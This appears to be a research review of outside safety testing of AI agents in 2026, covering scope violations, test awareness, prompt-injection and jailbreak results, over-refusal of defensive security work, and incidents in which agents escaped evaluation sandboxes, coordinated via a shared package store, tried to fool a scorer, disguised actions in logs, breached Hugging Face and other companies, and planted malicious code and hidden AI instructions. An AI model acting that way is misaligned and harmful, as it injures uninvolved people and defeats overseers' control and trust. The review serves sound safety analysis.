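Training may explain part of this. OpenAI says it did not build decoy environments to train for this test, but its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Stealing a flag from the test's own infrastructure closely resembles ordinary cheating. Astra's training may not have generalised to attacks on an unrelated software project to reach a target, which resemble cheating less.

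The history of failure in AISI's scenarios could also have made Astra more likely to take unsanctioned actions, but it is not the whole explanation. Astra still took such actions in a separate set of scenarios without compaction messages, for example by opening false accounts to get free computing. AISI chose those scenarios because GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in them, so the rates are not comparable with the main results.

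Greater ability may have mattered too. An agent has to get through several difficult steps to reach the last stage of AISI's test, and a weaker model might give up or run out of budget first. Sol's 6% could therefore partly reflect a lack of skill. This can't explain OpenAI's result, where the more capable model held back.

OpenAI's finding of no attacks in the decoy test is good evidence about a narrow kind of temptation. OpenAI also reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of the test's runs. If that figure covers all the runs, there were at least 400, and a true attack rate above about 0.75% would probably have produced at least one attack. But the test used only two planted services, and OpenAI acknowledges that it provides limited evidence about other tasks.

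In another test in the same system card, Astra did not always respect limits. OpenAI put agents in office settings where they met a barrier, such as an access-denied message. Astra tried to get round it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI built this test after Astra's training was complete. Together, these results support OpenAI's claim that Astra respects many boundaries better than Sol does, but they are not grounds for assuming that it will respect an unfamiliar one.

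### Did the agents recognise the tests?

An agent that recognises a simulation may attack because it thinks nobody can get hurt, which could make AISI's rate for Astra too high. It may also behave well because it suspects a trap, which could make OpenAI's rate too low.

In AISI's test, Astra correctly identified some of the auditor's mistakes and sometimes cited the simulation as a reason for attacking. AISI's researchers concluded from reading transcripts that Astra did this more than the two older models, which may account for part of the increase in attacks.

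Souly and colleagues have three replies. First, Astra frequently attacked while it was still unsure, in some cases after describing the same target as probably real. It often wrote that it should treat the effects as real whatever it suspected, but it did not always hold back. Second, its stated suspicion may have been an excuse. Astra once called a file fingerprint fake, claiming it had 63 characters when it had the correct 64. In earlier real incidents, other developers' models had also wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting against them. Third, the attacks broke the instructions whether or not the targets were real.

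The first reply is the most convincing, because an agent that attacks when it is unsure would sometimes attack real people. The third is correct but proves less, because breaking a rule in a world the agent believes is fictional is weaker evidence that it is willing to do harm.

Astra's attack rate rose from 12% in the first version of AISI's test to 29% in the second, which was more realistic. This counts against the idea that Astra attacked only because the simulation looked fake, since more realism should then have lowered the rate. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because AISI also changed its measurements and gave the auditor more turns.

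Agents' suspicion that they are being tested also complicates OpenAI's decoy test. OpenAI used a language model to look for "metagaming", its term for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, and found a good deal of it in this test. Most of Astra's metagaming seemed to be about whether the task was impossible on purpose. An agent that suspects this may guess that the tester wants to see whether it will cheat.

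Apollo found a similar trend in its tests for deception. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5.

Testers can measure a model's suspicion that it is being tested only if the model writes it down. AISI found that its tools sometimes missed Astra's remarks about the simulation when they analysed a whole transcript at once, so it began checking each message separately.

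### From tempting scenarios to real use

The rate at which customers' agents will attack someone is roughly *q* × *p* × (1 − *b*), where *q* is the share of tasks that offer such a temptation, *p* is the chance that the agent gives in, and *b* is the share of attempts that safeguards block. AISI's test estimates only *p*, so none of these percentages is an estimate of the overall rate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one task in 10,000 offers the temptation and safeguards block nine attempts in ten. If the agent gives in 8% of the time, as it did in AISI's ten most tempting scenarios with an explicit scope, there would be 0.8 attacks per million tasks. AISI thinks that OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of what it saw.

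OpenAI tried to estimate behaviour in ordinary work more directly. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its employees, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and Sol continue from there with simulated tools. OpenAI reports that Astra seriously misbehaved in 34 tasks (0.063%) and Sol in 73 (0.135%). In one case, Astra extracted a service's secret key and used it to read messages without permission. In another, it altered a safeguard so it could deploy unreviewed code.

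Because these scenarios began as real work, they were less artificial than AISI's. When another model had to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose the simulated Astra version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When tasks where either model showed such awareness were excluded, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But employees' coding tasks include few of the long, failing cyberattacks that AISI simulated, so the low rate is weak evidence of how Astra behaves in those.

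Such temptations are much more common in cyber evaluations, where the tasks are hard and the classifiers that might block an attack are often off. In AISI's July tests on the live internet, agents took unsanctioned action in 19 instances across 122 attempts, according to the incident report that Willison quotes. This shows that agents go out of scope on real networks as well as simulated ones. It does not confirm Astra's rate, because those agents ran on other models and AISI had not told them how they could use the internet, according to OpenAI. A tester who relies on the prompt alone to keep an agent in scope should still expect some violations.

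## How well do agents' safeguards withstand outside attack?

An agent's safeguards face two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get hacking help that the developer forbids. In a prompt injection, someone else targets the user by hiding instructions in an email, web page or code file, and the agent follows them when it reads the text. Outside testers have succeeded at both, although OpenAI's later models have been harder to break.

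A defence against one kind of attack may not stop another. In one test scenario, injected text told an email assistant to mark a message as read so that its user would miss a contract deadline. A classifier designed to detect hacking would probably not flag this instruction, because it doesn't resemble hacking.

### A competition to hijack agents

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Gray Swan competition that CAISI and AISI helped analyse. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

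The competition had 41 scenarios, involving agents that used tools such as email or shopping services, agents that wrote code, and agents that operated a computer through screenshots. In each scenario, a user had asked for something harmless, and the participant controlled one piece of outside text that the agent would read. In 32 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and then gave the user a final answer that revealed nothing about it. In seven others, the harmful action alone was enough. Concealed attacks are more dangerous because most users read only the final answer.

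The published rates count a harmful action only if the agent also passed a concealment test, which makes the agents look safer than they were. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but passed the concealment test in only about half of those, so its published rate is 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%.

The attackers could also see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that a stranger sending a malicious email usually would not have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Most models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. When the researchers later tested Kimi K2 both ways, it was somewhat more vulnerable without reasoning (35%, against 30% with it), so some of the other models might have resisted attacks better in normal use.

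More capable models were not reliably safer. Across all the models, capability correlated only weakly with attack success, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, for example, scored about the same on a test of scientific knowledge, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. The developer seemed to matter more. The Claude and GPT models did best, which suggests that resistance depends largely on how a company trains its models.

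These results are for released models that are now well behind the frontier. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 agents and succeeded more than 60,000 times, also about 3%. The tasks and rules differed, so the similar success rates don't mean that agents had failed to improve. Gray Swan has since held further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the AI company Reflection. Gray Swan is also running a three-week contest against the complete agent products that customers use.

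### What carried over between models

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten a strong model usually worked on weaker ones too. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

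An attacker who practises on a weak, freely available model will therefore learn little about how to beat a strong one. But a single successful attack on a strong model can endanger the users of many other products, which is a good reason to keep such attacks private. The researchers published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but not on any closed model, and gave the full data to AISI and CAISI.

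Some attacks needed hardly any adaptation to different scenarios and models. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in how language models generally learn to follow instructions, and that developers should also limit what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text. That advice holds even if they are wrong about the cause, because such limits still work when the model has been fooled.

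### Why a rate per attempt misleads

A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high overall risk, because attackers can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, a 5% chance of success on each one gives about a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and 92% in 50. At 0.5% per attempt, the chance reaches 50% after about 140 attempts.

The competition's results depend heavily on the choice of measure. Only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Participants could see how an agent had responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for scoring. Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of submissions.

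Real attempts are rarely independent, so this calculation can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates the danger when some targets are much harder than others. Suppose an attack always succeeds in one scenario out of 20 and never succeeds in the other 19. The average success rate is then 5% after one attempt and still 5% after 50. Targets probably varied in a similar way in an earlier CAISI test, where repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to about 80%. If the attempts had been independent, two would have raised it to 82%.

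The calculation underestimates the danger when attackers learn from their failures or borrow a method that works. Successful attacks on several models in the competition surged after a few thousand attempts, possibly because someone had found an effective attack and reused it. Over the whole competition, though, successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, and participants had not run out of effective attacks when it ended.

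Testers can avoid much of this problem by measuring repeated attempts directly. Gray Swan did so for OpenAI with 1,810 attacks from its first-quarter and April rounds. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, already on sale. If every scenario were equally hard and the attempts were independent, Astra's figure would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt. A developer could truthfully publish either figure for Astra, but the per-attempt figure would sound far more reassuring.

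In OpenAI's internal test, the share of automated injection attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an 18-fold reduction, compared with roughly threefold in Gray Swan's test. But OpenAI trains its models against automated attacks of this kind, so Gray Swan's result is probably the better guide to how the models handle unfamiliar attacks.

Gray Swan's result has weaknesses. The attacks were months old, so they were probably not tailored to Astra, as a determined attacker's would be. After the 2025 competition, Gray Swan also gave developers the data on attacks against their own models. If it did the same in later rounds, OpenAI may have trained Astra on attacks similar to those in the test. Gray Swan's income also comes from security testing, and its clients and sponsors include developers. A government institute could use the data it receives to check the result with new attacks.

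### Breaking cyber safeguards before release

Testers of cyber safeguards mostly look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI gives these priority because a serious cyberattack takes an agent dozens or hundreds of turns, and devising a new jailbreak for every turn would soon become too much work for an attacker.

OpenAI's 2026 system cards report the following outside tests, all on models that were unreleased at the time.

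| Model | Outside tester | Reported effort | Found | State at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Six hours of expert work | A universal jailbreak | Safeguards updated, but AISI could not verify the final version |
| GPT-5.6 | AISI | Several rounds, with jailbreaks often developed within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round | Reported jailbreaks mitigated, but AISI expected to find more |
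| GPT-5.6 | Four private organisations | More than a month | Weaknesses, number not given | All findings mitigated |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private organisations | Not given | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria | No qualifying findings to fix |

The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-turn agentic tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the same account of AISI's findings.

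The GPT-5.6 results are more worrying in that a user with a jailbreak like AISI's might get close to what the model can do with its safeguards off. AISI's jailbreaks allowed long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing attacks, and seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

When testing GPT-5.6, AISI could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and watch in real time how the classifiers labelled its attempts. Without this access, which criminals lack, an outsider would probably have needed much longer than a few hours. But criminals far outnumber AISI's testers and can keep trying after launch.

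"Mitigated" also applies only to specific attacks. OpenAI tested its safeguards against the best universal jailbreak from its own automated search, which used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100 chips. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises, when jailbroken and 83.6% when not. The safeguards cut the jailbroken model's score to 10.0%, and further changes cut it to zero. So the layers around the model can stop an attack that the model itself does not resist. But the zero applies only to that jailbreak, and AISI broke GPT-5.6 again in every round, even though OpenAI kept improving the system in response to AISI's findings.

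The four organisations' failure to break Astra is evidence of progress. Jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer produced successful attacks on ExploitBench, the set of browser flaws that AISI and CAISI used for Kimi K3. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks, which the company then mitigated. The outside organisations either missed these or found nothing severe enough to count. The criteria had also changed. For GPT-5.6, a jailbreak first had to produce forbidden output on several examples, while a qualifying jailbreak on Astra also had to preserve the model's ability to do the work.

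The safeguards section of the Astra system card reports no test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which broke the cyber safeguards of both earlier models and has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, at OpenAI and elsewhere. This is a larger gap than the missing hours, because a month of testing that finds nothing is less informative than a day of testing by a team that has always succeeded.

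The effort needed to break a system can still rise greatly. For certain kinds of malicious request, the institute found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. At that ratio, a 15-minute job would take ten hours, which would deter a casual criminal but not a government. The extra time also gives developers more opportunity to notice what a user is doing and close the account.

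### The cost of refusing legitimate work

Defenders use many of the same techniques as attackers, so a safeguard that stops attackers often stops defenders too. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) measured how well eight released models distinguished between them. They built harmless practice servers and made them appear under the web addresses of real organisations. Four of the models refused 99% to 100% of the tasks on these servers.

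The researchers then inserted vulnerable pages into real websites from government, healthcare, power and transport, where they think an agent should always refuse. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of these tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task on the practice servers but none on the realistic sites. Agents worked out what kind of system they faced and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs.

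GPT-5.2, the strictest model on the realistic sites, is several generations old, so the figures from the Gray Swan and Carnegie Mellon University researchers are weak evidence about current products. More recent figures, for GPT-6 Astra, come from OpenAI itself. Security teams often write a small working attack, called a proof of concept, to check whether a flaw is dangerous enough to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of proof-of-concept tasks for ordinary users and 92% for vetted defenders in OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme. For simulated attacks that an organisation has authorised on itself, it completed 7.4% of tasks for ordinary users and 76.9% for the vetted defenders.

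Most of these refusals are deliberate, because OpenAI cannot tell whether an unknown user owns the system they want to attack. Vetting is a reasonable solution for large security teams, but it helps students and volunteer open-source maintainers less, at least while OpenAI is starting with a limited set of organisations. Advisers OpenAI consulted on GPT-5.5 wanted many kinds of authorised vulnerability research to stay generally available, provided the work was limited to owned, open-source or laboratory systems and produced only defensive results.

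Attackers can also choose a model with weaker safeguards. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a test in which Scale AI, a company that sells this kind of testing, put 1,849 misuse prompts to six models in September. The worst, an open-weight model, gave harmful and usable help on 44% of them, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16% and the best two below 1%. These figures need caution because an AI judge did the grading, each test was a single prompt rather than an agent's task, and a model that refused everything would have scored a perfect 0%.

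Even so, the gap weakens the case for refusing routine questions. Oathout and colleagues argue that when a closed model won't explain a common security tool, a defender loses some help, while an attacker can ask an open-weight model instead. Refusal protects more when the closed model can do something open-weight models cannot, such as breaking into a well-defended network. OpenAI has moved partly in this direction with Astra by applying a stricter limit to accounts it considers high-risk, so it does not have to refuse the same borderline requests from everyone.

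## How did OpenAI's evaluation environment fail in July 2026?

The attack on Hugging Face began in a test that OpenAI ran without outside testers. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand and thought it was secure, but agents escaped, broke into another company and later took over part of OpenAI's own research network. Outsiders became involved only afterwards, when they investigated what had happened.

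### A sandbox with a shared store

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack and use it to retrieve a flag. OpenAI ran the tasks with its cyber classifiers off. According to METR, nearly all the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never planned to release.

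Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact agents on other tasks. Because agents often need to install software, OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog that OpenAI hosted on its own network. The store was connected to the internet so that it could download packages, and because many sandboxes used it at once, it also linked agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart.

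### Warnings in May and June

The first signs appeared in training runs. On 12 May, an agent that could not find a file it needed left a note in the store asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the store as a message board. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that this required no hacking, because it had given the agents a shared login. The agents were no longer isolated from each other, and by 26 May agents had also used a flaw in the store to reach the internet.

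An internal team noticed the message board and the internet access in late May, but escalation failed, and the leaders who handled the next incident did not know about the board or understand its significance.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used the shared login and another flaw to gain administrator rights over the store. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other systems. Escalation failed again, even though monitoring had worked this time, because the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents kept their access for another week, until their traffic crashed the store late on 4 July.

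On 5 July, responders found the compromise and took the store offline. OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the flaw that had allowed administrator access and rebuilt the store, which also erased the message board. OpenAI resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

After this repair, many agents still shared a store that could reach the internet. The repair also could not undo what the research model had learned while training with the message board and internet access available. OpenAI later found that this training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing the systems around them.

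OpenAI also resumed testing without adding enough monitoring to catch a second attack on the store. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Jake Williams, a security practitioner, calls this "nothing short of negligence". Williams is right that OpenAI could have watched the store more closely without knowing which flaw the agents would find next, though his wording is harsh given that the company had fixed the known flaw within two days.

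### The attack and its discovery

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt store. Later that day they set up a new message board. On 9 July, an agent broke out of its container into the virtual machine around it and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the store instead.

The store provided a way around both the sandbox and the network controls, although they looked like separate barriers. Two barriers that each fail one time in a hundred will both fail only once in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but that calculation does not apply when the same service can be used to bypass both.

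On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials already exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used such credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on 41 of its production servers. They took full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. They went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

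OpenAI's monitoring failed at this stage. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut the agents off on 13 July, while OpenAI still did not know its agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the breach publicly on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

Luck may have limited the damage. METR found that many agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. It suspects that some outside process killed them but does not know why, and OpenAI's timeline lists no intervention that day.

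At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, one of OpenAI's own monitoring tools flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the store. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from an internal OpenAI service and took control of one of the company's servers. OpenAI had no quick way to halt every run of a given test and has since begun building one.

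On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, which helped the companies realize they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part on 21 July.

### Impossible tasks and missing safeguards

Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

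The benchmark's creators think even more of it is broken. They estimate, in a figure METR cites, that 30% to 40% of the targets, or about 270 to 360 tasks, are impossible to attack through the intended vulnerability. But OpenAI's models had answered 700 tasks correctly at least once. If they did so through the intended vulnerability, at most 198 tasks could be impossible. Either the estimate is too high or the models got dozens of their answers some other way. OpenAI's scoring would not have detected the difference, because it checked only the flag.

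OpenAI also gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can use. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. When a task had no solution, agents with these budgets had days to look for a way to cheat.

Switching off the classifiers is normal in a capability test, but the lack of monitoring is harder to justify, because a monitor that only raises an alarm does not lower an agent's score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company already used other models to read agents' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations.

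OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after the incident, so the July versions might have done worse. An alert would also have had to lead to a decision to stop, which the one on 27 June did not.

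The evaluations also lacked the system prompt and agent harness that OpenAI uses in its products. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that its production harness and prompt could cut the rate more than a hundredfold, but calls these experiments preliminary. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another.

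A reduction of that size would be very valuable, but it might not have prevented the incident. A hundredth of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack is still seven, and a single agent started the main message board. The true effect could be larger or smaller because the agents influenced one another. OpenAI also gives no ExploitGym scores for the production set-up, so it is unclear whether making agents more restrained would distort the measurement of their ability. In principle it need not, because an agent can attack its assigned target as hard as it can while staying within its scope.

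OpenAI did not publish the prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), so outsiders cannot judge how much the original instructions contributed. METR reports that the prompt included clear instructions to use only the intended vulnerability and a warning that any other approach would fail.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

METR and Redwood Research published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI. METR and Redwood's findings covered the agents' conduct but not OpenAI's safeguards or response. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the main message board. Those 1,200 posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

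More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began soon joined in, and many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results might help the others. A propensity test of a single agent would not reveal this kind of behaviour.

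The investigators and OpenAI agree on much of the explanation. Both blame impossible tasks and long runs, and found that agents tried to deceive the automated scorer much more than they tried to deceive people. They differ more over how often agents showed restraint. OpenAI quotes several agents that refused to take part. METR found some refusals too, but concluded that ethical concerns very rarely limited what the agents did.

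They also differ over why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI said the agents wanted the test's solutions. But METR and Redwood found that within four hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. The agents had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating, so most wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. They were wrong, and could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

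METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR did not check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap, so the exact split is uncertain. By August, OpenAI also described the agents as preoccupied with the scorer, but still called the search for solutions a primary driver.

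Keeping the answers off the internet would not have prevented this attack, because the agents already had them. It might have helped if the agents had only been looking for answers. Telling them exactly how the test was scored might have prevented the attack, but it would also have made cheating easier.

OpenAI's and METR's accounts conflict more directly about the records. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But METR found the disguised actions in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. In one case, an agent had made a harmless command appear to return a different result. OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs. METR saw no sign that agents had managed to rewrite earlier entries.

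METR did not have access to the main model, so it could not test whether the model would go further under other conditions. It also did not study how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, although The Decoder reports that METR has separately documented 44 incidents of misbehaviour by major developers' agents. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims, so agreement between the two accounts on some points does not amount to a full audit of OpenAI's version.

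CrowdStrike worked on the part that METR did not cover. It checked what the models had done in OpenAI's own network, and also helped validate OpenAI's account of what they did in Hugging Face's network and how other companies were affected. CrowdStrike brought expertise in network intrusions that METR's reviewers did not claim to have. But it was one of the experts retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers, and OpenAI does not specify which of its own findings CrowdStrike confirmed. Readers therefore have less information for judging CrowdStrike's review than METR's, because METR published its methods and its disagreements.

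CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

### Could an earlier outside test have prevented it?

An outside security team with access to the harness could probably have found some of the weaknesses before July, but not all of them.

| Weakness | Would an outside test have found it? | Reason |
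|---|---|---|
| A login shared by many agents | Very likely | The configuration showed it |
| A shared store with internet access | Very likely | A network map would show it, and a tester could leave a note in one sandbox and read it from another |
| No monitoring of agents' reasoning | Likely | A rehearsed escape would have set off no such alarm |
| Staff who let a suspicious run continue | Possibly | The test would have had to include the on-call staff |
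| Unknown flaws in the store | Probably not all | Nobody had reported them, and the agents found several |
| Hundreds of agents pooling their work | Probably not | A few human testers would not have behaved this way |

The unknown flaws are the best reason not to expect too much from outside testing. OpenAI's own checks had missed them, and an outside team with a few days might have done no better. A team that found one flaw might still have missed the next, since agents escaped again within days of OpenAI's first repair. A test in April would also have examined an installation that OpenAI replaced in July.

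But even without finding a flaw, testers can assume that an attacker controls the package store and check what the attacker could reach from there. In this case, that would have included the internet. OpenAI could then have limited the store's connections or given each agent a separate copy, without knowing which flaw the agents would use. This kind of test would probably have been more useful than a longer search for individual bugs.

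Outside testers who examined only release candidates and their evaluations would have had no reason to look at training, where the trouble began, or at the main model, which was never due for release. To catch the early signs, they would have needed access to the research infrastructure that training and testing shared.

A good report would not have been enough by itself. OpenAI's own staff saw the message board in May and again in June, and the tests continued. Senior managers might have taken an outside finding more seriously, or it might also have failed to stop the tests. It would have had the best chance of preventing the attack if OpenAI had agreed beforehand not to run such tests until someone had fixed the problem and the outside testers had checked the fix.

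## How did tests run by outsiders reach real systems?

In OpenAI's July test, agents had to exploit a flaw to reach the internet. In Irregular's environment, agents found a connection left open by accident, and in an AISI test, AISI had given them internet access. In both the Irregular and AISI tests, agents then attacked people and companies that had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic at first mainly blamed the environment, but later investigations also found serious faults in its models.

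### Four Claude models in Irregular's environment

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began searching its old evaluation runs. By the next day it had found six runs, in three exercises, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

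Each exercise was a capture-the-flag task with a fictional target. In its prompt, Anthropic told the agent that it had no internet access but did not specify which systems were in scope. The agents worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six runs. After failing to find the flag on its assigned target, it searched further and found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. In all four runs it recognised that the company's system was real and carried on. Anthropic's July account mentions stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's data. Its September assessment, which examines the most aggressive of the four runs, adds that the agent copied users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted an account. The attack ended only when the company's system stopped responding.

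Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, to get the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems installed it before PyPI's automatic checks removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that examine new packages. One of the systems leaked credentials, which the agent used to enter that company's database. Mythos 5 kept going and was preparing another malicious package when the run timed out.

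The environment automatically shut down an unreleased research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model then scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's systems. It stopped after it saw the name of a real company and concluded that the company was not part of the exercise.

The fourth case, which Anthropic's first search missed, dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times. It also gained administrator access to a stranger's system and read one person's private information, and it stopped only when it used up its token budget.

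### One misconfiguration, several ways out

The agents reached real systems by different routes. In the Opus 4.7 exercise, the agent's container had a direct connection to the internet. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 got out through other machines in the exercise. Mythos 5 used credentials it found inside its exercise. A tester who checked only the agent's starting machine would probably have found the direct connection but missed the other openings.

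Irregular's explanation, a misconfiguration and not an escape, fits these facts. But it explains only how the agents got out, not what they did next. Irregular and Anthropic also share responsibility for the missed warning signs. Anthropic says that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and the broken command for ending a task was in Anthropic's own harness.

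Models from OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems. Meta published a notice in August about an outside cyber evaluation of its model Muse Spark 1.1. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) lists it among similar incidents. In OpenAI's case at Irregular, a fictional name matched a real website, as in the Opus 4.7 case. Checking the names beforehand would have been an easy way to avoid that confusion, but it would not have helped in Anthropic's other three cases.

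The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* concludes that this is a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, not a set of independent model failures. That fairly describes the network fault, but it does not explain why something similar happened in AISI's own research environment, where internet access was intentional.

### AISI's test on the live internet

In late July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. Virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, but the agents had internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers were off.

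Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

These numbers suggest a real difference between the models. If every run had been equally likely to go wrong, the chance of Mythos 5 accounting for at least nine of the ten affected runs would have been less than one in a thousand. However, that calculation assumes the runs were independent, and they were not entirely independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. According to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, Sol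 probably came across this material.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes, to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files, some of them malicious, and tried to plant hidden instructions for AI coding tools.

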